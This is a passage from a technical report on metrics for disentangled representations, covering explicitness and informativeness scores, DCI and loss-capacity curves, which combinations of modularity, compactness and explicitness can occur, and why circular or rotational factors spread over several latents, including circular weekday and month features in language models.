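I_V(z → v) = H_V(v) − H_V(v | z).

Here H_V(v | z) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V achieves with the code, and H_V(v) is the lowest that any predictor in V achieves without it. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true value. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, it equals R² times the variance of the factor.

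An intercepted message in cipher has high mutual information with the sender's plans, but almost no usable information for a reader who cannot break the cipher. Decrypting the message greatly increases the usable information without adding to the mutual information. An encoder can do the same for pictures. Its code cannot contain more information about an object's size than the pixels do, but a linear probe may recover the size much better from the code. A claim that a code is explicit is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the family of predictors.

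### The area under the ROC curve

Ridgeway and Mozer's explicitness score assumes that factors take discrete values. For each value of each factor, they fit a logistic regression that uses the whole code to tell that value from all the others. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the latents into a probability, and the user must choose how high that probability has to be to count as a yes.

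The ROC curve plots the fraction of true cases the classifier accepts against the fraction of false cases it accepts, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The explicitness of the code is the mean area over all values of all factors. Ridgeway and Mozer also tried radial basis function networks, whose units respond to the input's distance from a centre, but found logistic regression more robust. The score is still in use, for example in *L-VAE* (2025).

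Averaging over values gives more weight to factors with many values. One of Ridgeway and Mozer's datasets, small NORB, contains photographs of 50 toys, and they reduced camera elevation and azimuth to two values each, so 50 of the 54 areas in the mean are for the identity of the toy.

The score also penalizes ordered factors. Suppose a latent copies a factor with the equally common values 1, 2, 3 and 4. The classifiers for 1 and 4 are perfect. The classifier for 2 can only rank low values first or high values first. At best it places 2 above 3 and 4 but below 1, which gives an area of 2/3, and the same is true for 3. The mean is 0.83, and with 40 values it would be 0.76. An exact copy of the factor, which is ideal for Eastwood and Williams, therefore scores well below 1. Ridgeway and Mozer themselves list a four-valued factor along one latent as modular and compact but not explicit, which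 is consistent with the score.

For angles, by contrast, a linear classifier can do better than a linear regression. If the angle in the running example took eight evenly spaced values, they would lie on a circle in z3 and z4, and a line could separate any one of them from the rest, giving an ROC area of 1. A linear regression that predicts the angle as a number from 0 to 2π explains only 61% of the variance. Whether the angle counts as explicit therefore depends on whether it is treated as a set of categories or as a number.

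### Prediction error in the DCI framework

Eastwood and Williams measure informativeness by the error of the probe. They divide the root-mean-square error by the factor's standard deviation, so a probe that always guesses the mean has an error of 1. For the teapot pictures, the average errors over the five factors were:

| Model | Lasso | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.44 | 0.27 |
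| VAE | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.23 | 0.13 |

InfoGAN ranked first of the four models with the linear probe but third with the random forest. Its latents were mostly linearly related to the factors, while the two VAEs contained more information in a form that a linear probe could not extract. For this reason, Eastwood and Williams consider the forest's error the better measure of informativeness.

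Much of the VAEs' difficulty came from azimuth, which covers a full circle. The VAE's error for azimuth was 0.61 with the lasso and 0.14 with the forest. A linear probe would have an error of 0.63 even if the code represented azimuth perfectly as a sine and cosine pair, so a large linear error does not mean that the angle is missing from the code.

Eastwood and Williams warn that informativeness overlaps with modularity when the probe is weak. The information a linear probe can extract depends partly on how well the model has separated the factors. They say the overlap shrinks as the probe gets stronger and disappears for a probe of unlimited capacity.

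Whether a probe can recover a factor depends on how the factors are mixed as well as on the strength of the probe. In the code with the alternating symbols, one latent mixes colour and symbol in a way that a linear probe cannot separate. In the running example, z1 and z2 mix size and hue linearly, so a linear probe recovers both exactly. When the mixing is linear, low error with a linear probe is therefore not evidence of modularity.

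### The loss-capacity curve

With a single probe, a high error can mean that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple. Eastwood and colleagues distinguish these cases by training a series of probes of increasing capacity and plotting each probe's test loss against its capacity. The capacity of a random forest, for example, can be the maximum depth of its trees. Informativeness depends on the lowest loss on the curve, and explicitness depends on the area between the curve and a horizontal line at that loss.

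Let ℓₜ be the loss at capacity κₜ, and let ℓ_min be the lowest loss, which the code reaches at step t*. The area is

A = Σ ( (ℓₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ)/2 − ℓ_min ) (κₜ − κₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs from t = 2 to t*. The explicitness score is

E = 1 − A / ( ½ (κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best) ),

where ℓ_base is the loss of a trivial guess, such as the factor's mean, and ℓ_best is the lowest loss one could hope for, usually 0. The denominator is the area under a straight line from the trivial loss at the smallest capacity to the best loss at the largest.

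The table gives five invented curves, with capacities from 0 to 4, a trivial loss of 1 and a best loss of 0:

| Code | Losses at capacities 0 to 4 | I | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Mostly easy | 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Steady gain | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Enciphered | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | −0.75 |
| Empty | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the mostly easy code, the average loss is 0.3 over the first step and 0.1 over the second. Its lowest loss is 0, so the area is 0.4. The denominator is ½ × 4 × 1 = 2, so E = 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8.

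The empty code has perfect explicitness because no probe improves on the simplest one. E is therefore meaningless without I, and unlike Ridgeway and Mozer's score, it cannot be used to detect a missing factor. In the first two rows, the mostly easy code does at least as well as the noisy copy with every probe but has a lower E, because the formula compares each code with its own best result. E measures the share of recoverable information that is easy to recover. For someone who can use only a linear probe, the left end of the curve is more useful.

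The score E also depends on the largest capacity the experimenter tests. If the capacities went up to 8 and the mostly easy code stayed at zero loss, the denominator would double and E would rise to 0.9.

*Pareto Probing* (2020), an earlier proposal for language representations, also compares the accuracy of probes with their complexity. It combines the two in a single number, which likewise requires an upper limit on complexity. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) has since applied the separate E score to language models.

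### Mixed labels and noisy labels

Eastwood and colleagues tested the scores on artificial codes whose properties they knew in advance. They used MPI3D, about a million photographs of a robot arm holding objects, with seven labelled factors: the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour, and two rotations of the arm. They built two codes directly from these labels, without training an encoder:

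- For the noisy labels, each latent is one factor plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.01.
- For the mixed labels, each latent is a weighted sum of all the factors with almost equal weights. Tiny random differences between the weights ensure that a linear map can undo the mixing.

The researchers used three families of probes. The first starts with a linear probe and moves on to increasingly wide neural networks with two hidden layers. The second fits a linear classifier to between 2⁴ and 2¹⁷ random Fourier features, which are random cosine functions of the code. The third consists of forests of 100 trees with maximum depths from 1 to 32. Neural networks have no built-in importance scores, so for the first two families the researchers estimated how much each latent contributed to predictive performance.

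| Code | Probes | D | C | I | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | Neural networks | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Noisy labels | Random features | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Noisy labels | Random forests | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Mixed labels | Neural networks | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mixed labels | Random features | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Mixed labels | Random forests | 0.17 | 0.21 | 1.0 | 0.72 |

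The noisy labels are almost perfectly modular and compact, and simple probes read them about as well as complex ones do. But the noise has destroyed some information, so informativeness stays near 0.89 whichever probe is used. The mixed labels have low modularity (D) and compactness (C) scores, which would be 0 if the mixing were perfectly even. Yet a linear probe, the simplest in the neural-network family, recovers every factor from them.

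With random forests as probes, the explicitness of the mixed labels falls to 0.72, although the code is the same and their informativeness stays at 1.0. To undo the mixing, a probe must compare latents that are almost identical. A weighted sum does this in one step, but a tree needs many splits.

These controls are strong evidence that E and D measure different things, since the two scores differ by almost the full range of the scale on one code. But the mixed labels have no noise, so a perfect E here does not mean that the same linear probe would work on a slightly noisy code. To undo nearly equal mixing, the probe needs very large weights, which would also magnify any noise in the latents.

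### The choice of probe and scale

Trained models show the same dependence on the probe. Hsu and colleagues call earlier explicitness measures "rather ad hoc" and replace them with the usable information of Xu and colleagues, taking V to be the linear models. They divide the usable information about each factor by H_V(v), which gives R² for a numerical factor, and average over the factors. In the running example, size and hue score 1 and the angle scores 0.61, so the code scores 0.87.

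They compared this score with random-forest informativeness on the same models. The models included a plain autoencoder, which learns to rebuild its input from the code, and their own version, in which each latent can take only ten values. Averaged over four datasets, their version raised the linear score only from 0.81 to 0.84, but raised the forest score from 0.81 to 0.95. On MPI3D, the plain autoencoder scored higher with linear probes (0.72 against 0.63) but slightly lower with forests (0.83 against 0.85). A plausible reason is that a tree splits on one latent at a time and so benefits from discrete, modular latents, while a linear probe gains little from either property.

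Like the ROC area, the linear score of Hsu and colleagues combines how much information the code has about a factor with how easily that information can be read. An R² of 0.6 can come from a noisy copy of the factor or from an exact but nonlinear encoding of it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the second case, in which a highly nonlinear code can have high mutual information with a factor but little usable information about it.

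Strong probes are needed to tell these cases apart, but they also have problems. *LatentVerse* (2026), a set of tools for evaluating codes, includes a test with labels that are deliberately hard to read. Accuracy rose from 0.11 with a linear probe to 0.44 with a five-layer network, so the linear probe missed most of what the network found. But on codes with no information about the labels, the most complex probe did worse than simpler ones, which suggests instability or overfitting. A strong probe's best result is therefore only a lower limit on what the code contains. Carbonneau and colleagues found predictor-based scores to be the best family in their comparison, provided that researchers set the parameters carefully.

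The loss-capacity curve also needs a scale for capacity, and neural networks have no obvious one. Eastwood and colleagues count the parameters beyond those of a linear probe and usually take the logarithm. Suppose the losses are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 at capacities of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. On a logarithmic scale the three steps between capacities are equally wide, and E is 0.33. On a linear scale the last step covers nine tenths of the range, and E is 0.94. When they switched scales on real codes, the scores changed but the ranking stayed essentially the same, except for raw pixels with neural-network probes. Rankings of codes scored on the same scale therefore seem fairly robust to the choice of scale, but E scores from papers that use different scales are not comparable.

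### Whether linearity belongs in the definition

Shu and colleagues divide Ridgeway and Mozer's explicitness into informativeness and simplicity, and leave simplicity out of their own definition of disentanglement.

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) also separates the requirement that a disentangled code cover all the factors from the requirement that a linear decoder be able to recover them. It reports general agreement on the first but not on the second. Most models are not trained for linear decoding, although several scores penalise codes that do not allow it. The paper's own definition does not require linear decoding.

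One reason to leave linearity out is that it depends on how people choose to measure a factor. Suppose a latent equals the edge length of a cube, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A linear probe recovers the edge length perfectly but explains only 84% of the variance in volume, though the two are the same factor on different scales.

A definition of disentanglement that leaves out simplicity allows some strange codes. For example, a latent could number eight sizes in scrambled order, so that neighbouring values stood for very different sizes. This code would be modular, compact and fully informative, but a reader would need a lookup table to use it. Shu and colleagues state that their definition does not require a latent to rise or fall steadily with its factor.

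Higgins and colleagues define a stricter "linear disentangled representation", in which "linear" instead describes how the code changes when something in the world changes. In their example, an object moves on a grid whose opposite edges join, so a step off the right side brings it back on the left. If the code gives the horizontal position as a sine and cosine pair, each step to the right rotates the pair by a fixed angle, which is a linear operation. If the code gives the position as a plain number, each step adds a constant, which is not linear in the mathematical sense, and the step across the edge doesn't even add the same constant. Higgins and colleagues expect the linear version to help an agent learn the effects of its moves more efficiently.

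The two meanings give opposite rankings of the codes here. A linear probe recovers the position exactly from the plain number, but on a large grid it explains only about 61% of the variance in position from the sine and cosine.

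## Which combinations of the three criteria are possible

A code can meet or fail each of the three criteria, which gives eight combinations. Seven of them exist. The eighth, a code that is compact and explicit but not modular, is impossible when the factors are independent and the criteria are read strictly.

On the strict reading, compactness means exactly one latent per factor, and explicitness means that a linear boundary separates each value of every factor from that factor's other values.

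### A code for each combination

Let a and b be independent factors with values 0 and 1, and let v be a factor with values 1 to 4. Short codes built from these factors illustrate the seven combinations. The last column of the table shows how many of the sixteen codes that Ridgeway and Mozer drew and classified in an appendix are examples of each combination.

| Modular | Compact | Explicit | Code | Among the sixteen |
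|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | (a, b) | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | (v) | 3 |
| yes | no | yes | (a, a, b) | 2 |
| yes | no | no | (v, v) | 4 |
| no | yes | yes | none | 0 |
| no | yes | no | (2a + b) | 2 |
| no | no | yes | (a + b, a − b) | 1 |
| no | no | no | (2a + b, 2a + b) | 3 |

The code (v) puts the earlier four-valued factor on one latent and fails only on explicitness. Adding a second copy of v does not improve explicitness, because the four points still lie on a line. The latent 2a + b has the same layout as the earlier code with alternating symbols, so a threshold at 1.5 recovers a, but no single threshold recovers b. In the code (a + b, a − b), both latents mix the factors, but a linear probe recovers both factors because a is half the sum of the latents and b is half their difference.

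Apart from scaling, the code in the last row is the same as the non-modular example in *Enriching Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023). That example assigns the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8) to the four combinations of two bits.

Ridgeway and Mozer's sixteen codes consist of eight clean codes and a noisy version of each. Half of the sixteen encode two binary factors, and the other half encode a single factor with four values. Ridgeway and Mozer classify a factor spread over two latents as not compact, so their table follows the strict reading of compactness.

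None of the noisy codes is explicit, but the noise does not change whether a code is modular or compact. Every explicit code therefore has a noisy counterpart that differs only in explicitness. Three of the four combinations of modularity and compactness allow a code to be explicit.

### Why compact and explicit codes are modular

If a code is compact and explicit but not modular, some latent z carries two factors. Because the code is compact, no other latent carries either factor, so a probe has to read both from z.

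Two independent factors cannot both be explicit in a single latent z. A linear boundary on one latent is a threshold, and a factor with three or more values cannot be explicit there because its middle values need two thresholds. Both factors would therefore have to be binary, with one threshold each. Two thresholds divide the line into at most three intervals, and both factors are constant within each interval. Independent binary factors take four joint values, so three intervals are too few. For example, if a is 1 above 5 and b is 1 above 10, no value of z gives a = 0 and b = 1.

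The same result holds for numerical factors. If linear functions of z recover two factors exactly, then one factor is a linear function of the other, so they are not independent.

The argument needs four conditions:

- All joint values of the factors occur.
- The probe reads each factor only from the single latent that carries it.
- One threshold, or one straight line for a numerical factor, recovers the factor without error.
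- This is true of every factor, not just one.

A code can be compact and explicit without being modular if some joint values of the factors never occur. Take a collection of trees with two factors, whether a tree is over 5 metres tall and whether it is over 10 metres tall. No tree can be over 10 metres but not over 5. A single latent equal to the height is compact and explicit for both factors, but it is not modular.

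The second condition is slightly stronger than compactness measured by mutual information, because a probe can use a latent that carries no information about a factor to subtract another factor from a mixture. A perfect compactness score from the importance table guarantees the condition, since it means that the probe relies on one latent. The loose definition of compactness does not require the condition. If two latents count as "few", the rotated code (a + b, a − b) is compact, explicit and non-modular.

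Whether the third condition holds depends on the probe. A decision tree with three splits recovers b exactly from 2a + b, so the missing combination is possible if such a tree counts as simple.

The fourth condition explains an entry in Ridgeway and Mozer's table that might look like a counterexample. They tick explicitness for their compact, non-modular code, but only "for factor indicated by color". The other factor alternates along the line, like b in 2a + b. In their 2018 account of the criteria, Higgins and colleagues also treat explicitness as a requirement on all the factors.

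### How close a code can come

A code can come close to the missing combination, and how close it appears depends on the score. If the four joint values of a and b are equally common, even the best thresholds on one latent misread at least one factor in one of the four cases. If the latent is 2a + b, they read a with 100% accuracy and b with 75%. The areas under the ROC curve are also 1 and 0.75, so Ridgeway and Mozer's explicitness score, the mean of the two, is 0.88 for a code that encodes both factors in one latent.

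A code that looks almost explicit on one score can look clearly inexplicit when explicitness is measured by linear regression. When independent factors share a latent, the fractions of their variance that the latent explains linearly add up to at most 1, because they are squared correlations of the latent with uncorrelated variables. The average over k factors in one latent is therefore at most 1/k. For the latent 2a + b, the fractions are 0.8 for a and 0.2 for b, which average 0.5.

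### Counting latents and factors

Some combinations also become impossible when the number of latents is limited. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that if a code has as many latents as factors and represents every factor, perfect modularity implies perfect compactness.

A modular code that carries every factor is also compact if it has as many latents as factors. Each latent in a modular code carries at most one factor, so each factor needs a different latent. With equal numbers of each, no latents are left over, so exactly one latent carries each factor.

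The reverse does not hold. The code (2a + b, 0) has two latents for two factors and is compact, but its first latent carries both factors and its second is dead. Carbonneau and colleagues note that a dead latent is unavoidable in such a case. The same counting gives the other relations, for codes that represent every factor:

| Number of latents | A modular code | A compact code |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than factors | cannot exist | is never modular |
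| Equal to factors | is always compact | is modular unless a latent is dead |
| More than factors | may or may not be compact | has dead latents |

With equal numbers, the two combinations that are modular but not compact are therefore impossible, which leaves five of the eight.

A modular code with more latents than factors can be less compact, but its completeness has a lower limit. If the DCI modularity score is 1 and there are M latents and N factors, the minimum average completeness is log_M N, reached when the factors divide the latents equally. For the ten latents and five factors of the teapot comparison, this minimum is 0.70. With 100 latents and five factors, it is 0.35. Perfect completeness does not set a similar minimum for modularity. In (2a + b, 0), a decision tree recovers both factors from the first latent, so completeness is 1 while modularity is 0.

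Carbonneau and colleagues suggest that this link could explain why modularity and compactness scores sometimes correlate. If so, the correlation comes partly from the length of the codes researchers chose to compare and should weaken in longer codes.

The counting argument also requires each represented factor to have at least one latent that carries information about it by itself. One exception is a code whose first latent is a and whose second is the earlier latent that records only whether two evenly split factors, a and b, agree. This code determines both factors and is modular by mutual information, but neither latent alone carries information about b. The exception disappears if a modular latent must be a function of at most one factor, because the second latent depends on both.

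### Reading each factor from its own part of the code

Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, prove a related result without using any scores. They treat a code as a function of the factors and divide it into one component per factor, where a component is a single latent or a block of several. The code is modular if each component depends only on its own factor. They call it explicit if some decoder, however complicated, recovers all the factors, so their "explicitness" is what this report calls informativeness.

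The theorem is that if a code is modular and explicit in this sense, each factor can be recovered from its own component alone. Suppose two different sizes gave the same size component. If we switched between them while holding all the other factors fixed, no other component would change. The whole code would then stay the same, and no decoder could tell the sizes apart.

This proof assumes that the factors can occur in every combination. If every banana were yellow and every strawberry red, a code could omit the shape, and a decoder could still recover it from the colour.

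Zhang and Sugiyama conclude that modularity and explicitness should define disentanglement, as Ridgeway and Mozer had argued. The theorem supports this to the extent that compactness is valued for making a factor readable without the rest of the code. But it does not guarantee that the factor occupies a single latent, since a component may contain two copies of the factor.

The converse of the theorem is false. Zhang and Sugiyama describe a code in which every component holds a copy of all the factors. A decoder can take the size from one component and the hue from another, but neither component is modular.

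### Perfect scores and permutations

With the DCI scores, the counting argument applies to the importance table. Eastwood and colleagues prove that if modularity (D) and compactness (C) are both 1, and there are as many latents as factors, the table is a permutation matrix, with one 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere.

The proof rests on the fact that an entropy is zero only when one share is 1 and the rest are 0:

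1. Since C is an average over the columns, C = 1 means that every column has zero entropy. Each column therefore contains a single 1.
2. Since D is a weighted average over the rows, D = 1 means that every row with any weight has zero entropy. No row can therefore contain two of the 1s.
3. With N factors there are N such 1s, all in different rows. There are only N rows, so each row contains exactly one.

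The condition on C is unnecessary when the table has as many rows as columns. Every column sums to 1 by convention, so it must have at least one nonzero entry, while D = 1 allows each row at most one. An N × N table can meet both requirements only if it is a permutation matrix.

If the matrix of importances is a permutation matrix, the probe uses a different latent for each factor. It may still predict the factors badly, because one can scale a bad probe's importances to sum to 1 too. Eastwood and colleagues therefore also require perfect informativeness before drawing conclusions about the code itself.

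### What perfect scores guarantee

In independent component analysis, a method identifies the factors if it recovers them up to acceptable ambiguities. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) gives an example with factors z₁, z₂ and z₃, where the three latents are 2z₃, −z₁ and z₂/2. Each latent is a single factor, rescaled or with its sign flipped, and the factors appear in a different order. The paper treats this as the strongest form of identifiability and says every metric should score 1 on such a code.

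Eastwood and colleagues connect three sets of perfect scores to three levels of identifiability. Here I is informativeness, and E is the explicitness score from the loss-capacity curve:

| Perfect scores | The latents equal the factors up to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I and E | an invertible linear map | (0.75 size + 0.25 hue, 0.25 size + 0.75 hue) |
| D, C and I | their order and an invertible curve for each factor | (exp(hue), exp(size)) |
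| D, C, I and E | their order and signs | (−hue, size) |

In the first row, perfect I and E together mean that even the simplest probe makes no errors. If that probe is linear, the factors are an exact linear function of the latents, and this function can be inverted when there are as many latents as factors.

The part of the running code that carries size and hue has perfect I and E, but its D and C are only 0.19 when size and hue are the only factors. Perfect I and E therefore do not imply modularity.

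In the second row, the importance table is a permutation matrix, so the probe for each factor uses a single latent. The probe makes no errors, so each factor is a function of its latent. If this function is invertible, the latent is also a function of the factor. The function may be curved, as in the example, where a linear probe would not recover the factors exactly.

When all four scores are perfect, each factor is a constant multiple of one latent, though the latents may be in a different order from the factors. Eastwood and colleagues scale factors and latents to unit variance, so the constant can only be 1 or −1. Without that scaling, the constant could be any nonzero number and could differ for each factor.

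### The conditions on the probe

These guarantees require equal numbers of latents and factors. The earlier rectangle code (length, length², width, width³) is an example with four latents and only two factors. A linear probe recovers length and width perfectly, so I and E are both 1. But no linear map turns length and width into the four latents, because two of them are nonlinear functions of the factors.

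The guarantee from D, C and I also requires the probe to be an invertible and differentiable function of the code. A latent's importance for a factor must be zero exactly when the probe for that factor does not depend on the latent.

Most importance measures give zero importance to a latent that the probe ignores, but some also give zero to a latent that the probe uses. Eastwood and colleagues warn that this can happen with measures based on average performance, because a latent may improve some predictions and worsen others. They used one such measure, SAGE, for their neural networks. They suggest possibly replacing it with the average absolute value of each latent's contribution, so that positive and negative contributions cannot cancel.

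The importances built into random forests avoid this problem, but forests are not invertible. Eastwood and colleagues still consider them a reasonable choice in practice, especially for categorical factors. The missing condition can matter a great deal, however, as this code for two binary factors shows:

- z1 = 2a + b
- z2 = 2b + a

A decision tree recovers a with one split on z1 and b with one split on z2. If we compute the scores from these two trees, the importance table is a permutation matrix and D, C, I and E are all 1. Yet either latent alone determines both factors. The trees don't use this extra information because each split tests only whether a latent is above the threshold.

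A linear regression would detect the mixing. It recovers a as (2z1 − z2)/3 and b as (2z2 − z1)/3, so both D and C fall to 0.08. Perfect scores from a forest therefore show that each factor can be read from a different latent, as in Zhang and Sugiyama's example with copies of all the factors, but not that each latent carries only one factor.

Of the probes Eastwood and colleagues tested, only the linear one, with importances taken from its weights, clearly satisfies all the conditions. They use this combination to prove recovery up to order and sign. The guarantee does not clearly cover the scores reported for their nonlinear probes, though it gives a reason to expect those scores to be meaningful.

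Measured scores are also rarely exactly 1. Eastwood and colleagues suggest using the score furthest from 1 to diagnose how a code fails to identify the factors. For example, low D and C with high I and E would point to linear mixing. This is useful, but the proofs do not establish how far a code with nearly perfect scores can be from the ideal.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues give an example in which a high D is misleading. Before the columns are scaled, their importance table has the rows (1, 0) and (0.01, 0.09). The second latent has 10% of its importance on the wrong factor and captures very little of either factor, but its weight in the average is so small that D is still 0.957. Scaling the columns to sum to 1 would leave D at about 0.96 and make the second factor look as well represented as the first. Only informativeness could then show that the code captures very little of the second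 factor.

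## One factor spread over several latents

Ridgeway and Mozer gave two reasons for leaving compactness out of the definition of disentanglement. Some factors, such as the orientation of an object, lose their natural similarity structure when encoded in a single latent, and a network that has to find a minimal code may be harder to train. Carbonneau and colleagues add that many useful factors, such as the identity of a speaker, are composites with no single scale. These three reasons differ in strength, and each would justify a different kind of spreading.

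### Why a circle does not fit on a line

Orientations form a circle. An object turned by 359° looks almost the same as one turned by 1°, but a latent that stores the angle as a number from 0° to 360° puts the two orientations at opposite ends of its range.

A cleverer latent might seem to avoid this by varying smoothly all the way round while still giving every orientation its own value. No such latent exists. Let f(θ) be any latent that changes continuously with the orientation θ, and compare each orientation with the opposite one:

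g(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + 180°).

Adding half a turn to θ swaps the two terms, so g(θ + 180°) = −g(θ). Since g is continuous and changes sign within half a turn, it must be zero somewhere. At that angle, two opposite orientations have the same value.

A single latent must therefore either jump at some orientation or give two opposite orientations the same value, which is the largest possible error. The code (cos θ, sin θ) avoids both problems because two orientations that differ by δ are always 2 sin(δ/2) apart, so 359° and 1° are as close as 10° and 12°.

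Neural networks are continuous functions, so an encoder can only approximate a jump with a very steep slope. Suppose a latent follows the angle correctly from 1° to 359° and then runs back through its whole range in the remaining 2°. It gives about 180° for an object at 0°, but it is wrong for fewer than 1% of orientations. This matters if the user cares about the worst error rather than the average. If the data covers only part of the circle, as with a door that opens to 90°, a single latent can represent the angle without a jump.

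The argument also does not justify dropping compactness altogether. A circle needs only two latents, so one could still require a code to use as few latents as the shape of the factor allows. By that standard, InfoGAN used one latent too many when it spread the teapots' azimuth over three.

### Three-dimensional rotation

Rotations in three dimensions need even more coordinates. In *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) use known results in topology to show that a code needs at least five coordinates to change continuously with the rotation and still determine it exactly, and that five are enough.

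This rules out the codes that engineers had mostly used, including Euler angles (three successive turns about set axes) and quaternions (four numbers). *PosePlaner* (2026) describes the problem with another, the axis-angle code, which is a vector that points along the axis of rotation and whose length is the angle. A half turn about an axis has the same result as a half turn about the opposite axis, so the encoder must output one of two opposite vectors, and it must switch from one to the other somewhere.

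Zhou and colleagues also propose a code with six coordinates, the first two columns of the 3 × 3 rotation matrix. In a true rotation matrix, these columns are perpendicular and have length 1. If a network's output doesn't quite meet these conditions, the decoder rescales the first column, subtracts from the second the part that lies along the first, and then rescales the second. These two columns then determine the third.

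In the simplest test, networks trained to output rotations had a mean error up to 14 times as high with discontinuous codes as with continuous ones. Even after training converged, the discontinuous codes produced errors of more than 170° at some rotations. Having more coordinates does not alone explain the improvement, because networks that output all nine entries of the matrix had larger errors than those that output six.

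This is good evidence that discontinuous codes are hard for networks to produce. It is less direct evidence about disentanglement, because Zhou and colleagues fixed the meaning of every coordinate in advance, whereas a disentangled code has to be learned. They also mention a robotics study that reached very low errors with a discontinuous code by limiting the range of the angles.

Extra coordinates do not help if the picture does not determine the rotation. For example, a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so a continuous encoder must return to its starting value even though the angle has changed. *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (2020) likewise proves that, in three dimensions, neither the five-coordinate nor the six-coordinate code removes the discontinuity for objects with rotational symmetry.

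### Weekdays and months in language models

Language models also spread some factors over two dimensions, without being designed to. Engels, Michaud and colleagues studied activations, the vectors that a model computes for each piece of text, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week lie in calendar order around one circle, and those for the months lie around another.

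The researchers tested whether models use these circles by asking Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Which day is two days from Monday?" They moved the activation for the day to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

Placing the days on a circle puts Sunday next to Monday and, unlike a line, makes every day explicit for a linear classifier. The proof about circles and lines does not explain this layout, because seven separate days could sit on a line without any jump.

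Researchers disagree about whether the model uses the space between the days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggests a continuous measure of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but the shifts for clock times were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

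Gupta and colleagues also moved activations halfway to the next day, which changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. The weekday therefore looks more like seven states arranged in a ring than a continuous angle.

A model that arranges values in a circle does not necessarily calculate by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle, but finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 in base 10 and then converting 14 to February.

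### The angle or its sine and cosine

Circular factors can also bring compactness into conflict with explicitness, but whether they do depends on what the probe has to predict. The table shows the fraction of variance that a linear probe explains when the angle θ runs evenly from 0 to 2π:

| Code | Target: θ | Target: cos θ and sin θ (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 1 | 0.30 |
| (cos θ, sin θ) | 0.61 | 1 |

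If the target is the angle as a number, the code θ is both compact and explicit. If the target is the angle's sine and cosine, θ alone explains 61% of the variance in the sine and none in the cosine, so an explicit code needs two latents.

The numerical target also depends on an arbitrary choice of which direction counts as zero. If a latent stores the same angle measured from the opposite side of the circle, it contains the same information, but a linear probe for the original angle explains only 25% of the variance. The average over all possible starting points is 20%. A linear probe on the sine and cosine explains 61% for any starting point. Since training without labels gives a model no information about where the labels start, the pair is the safer code even for someone who wants the angle as a number.

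The choice of target also affects compactness. If someone lists the sine and cosine as two factors, each occupies one latent and the pair is perfectly compact. But these factors depend on each other, since their squares add up to 1, and most of the scores assume independent factors.

### Composite factors

Carbonneau and colleagues give lighting and voices as examples of composites. A light source has a position, direction, colour, shape, size and intensity. A voice has a pitch, a speaking rate and many other properties that even speech experts have not fully identified. They argue that measuring compactness makes sense only for one-dimensional factors. For composites they prefer modularity, which requires the latents that encode lighting to encode nothing else.

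One reply is that the low score comes from the label rather than the code. Suppose a code has ten latents, and six of them each encode a different independent property of a lamp. If each property has its own label, each has a completeness of 1. If the single label "lighting" covers all six properties, and a probe relies equally on their latents, completeness falls to 1 − log₁₀ 6 ≈ 0.22. On this view, finer labels would raise the score without any change to the code.

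This reply works only if someone can name and measure the parts, which is easy for a lamp in a rendering program but much harder for a voice. The reply also fails for three-dimensional rotation. Higgins and colleagues point out that turning an object by 90° about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order. They therefore treat the whole rotation as a single factor rather than as three, one for each axis.

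### Redundancy and training

Ridgeway and Mozer also suggest that forcing a network to find a minimal code may trap it in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though better ones exist. In their view, redundancy helps by making many solutions equally good.

The number of solutions grows with the number of latents. With five factors and five latents, there are 120 ways to give each factor its own latent. With ten latents there are 30,240 ways, and five latents stay unused. If those five may instead hold copies, so that every latent carries exactly one factor, there are more than five million ways. But the increase from 120 to 30,240 requires only spare latents, not copies, so a long code can provide many solutions and still be compact. The number of solutions also doesn't show how easily training reaches one of them.

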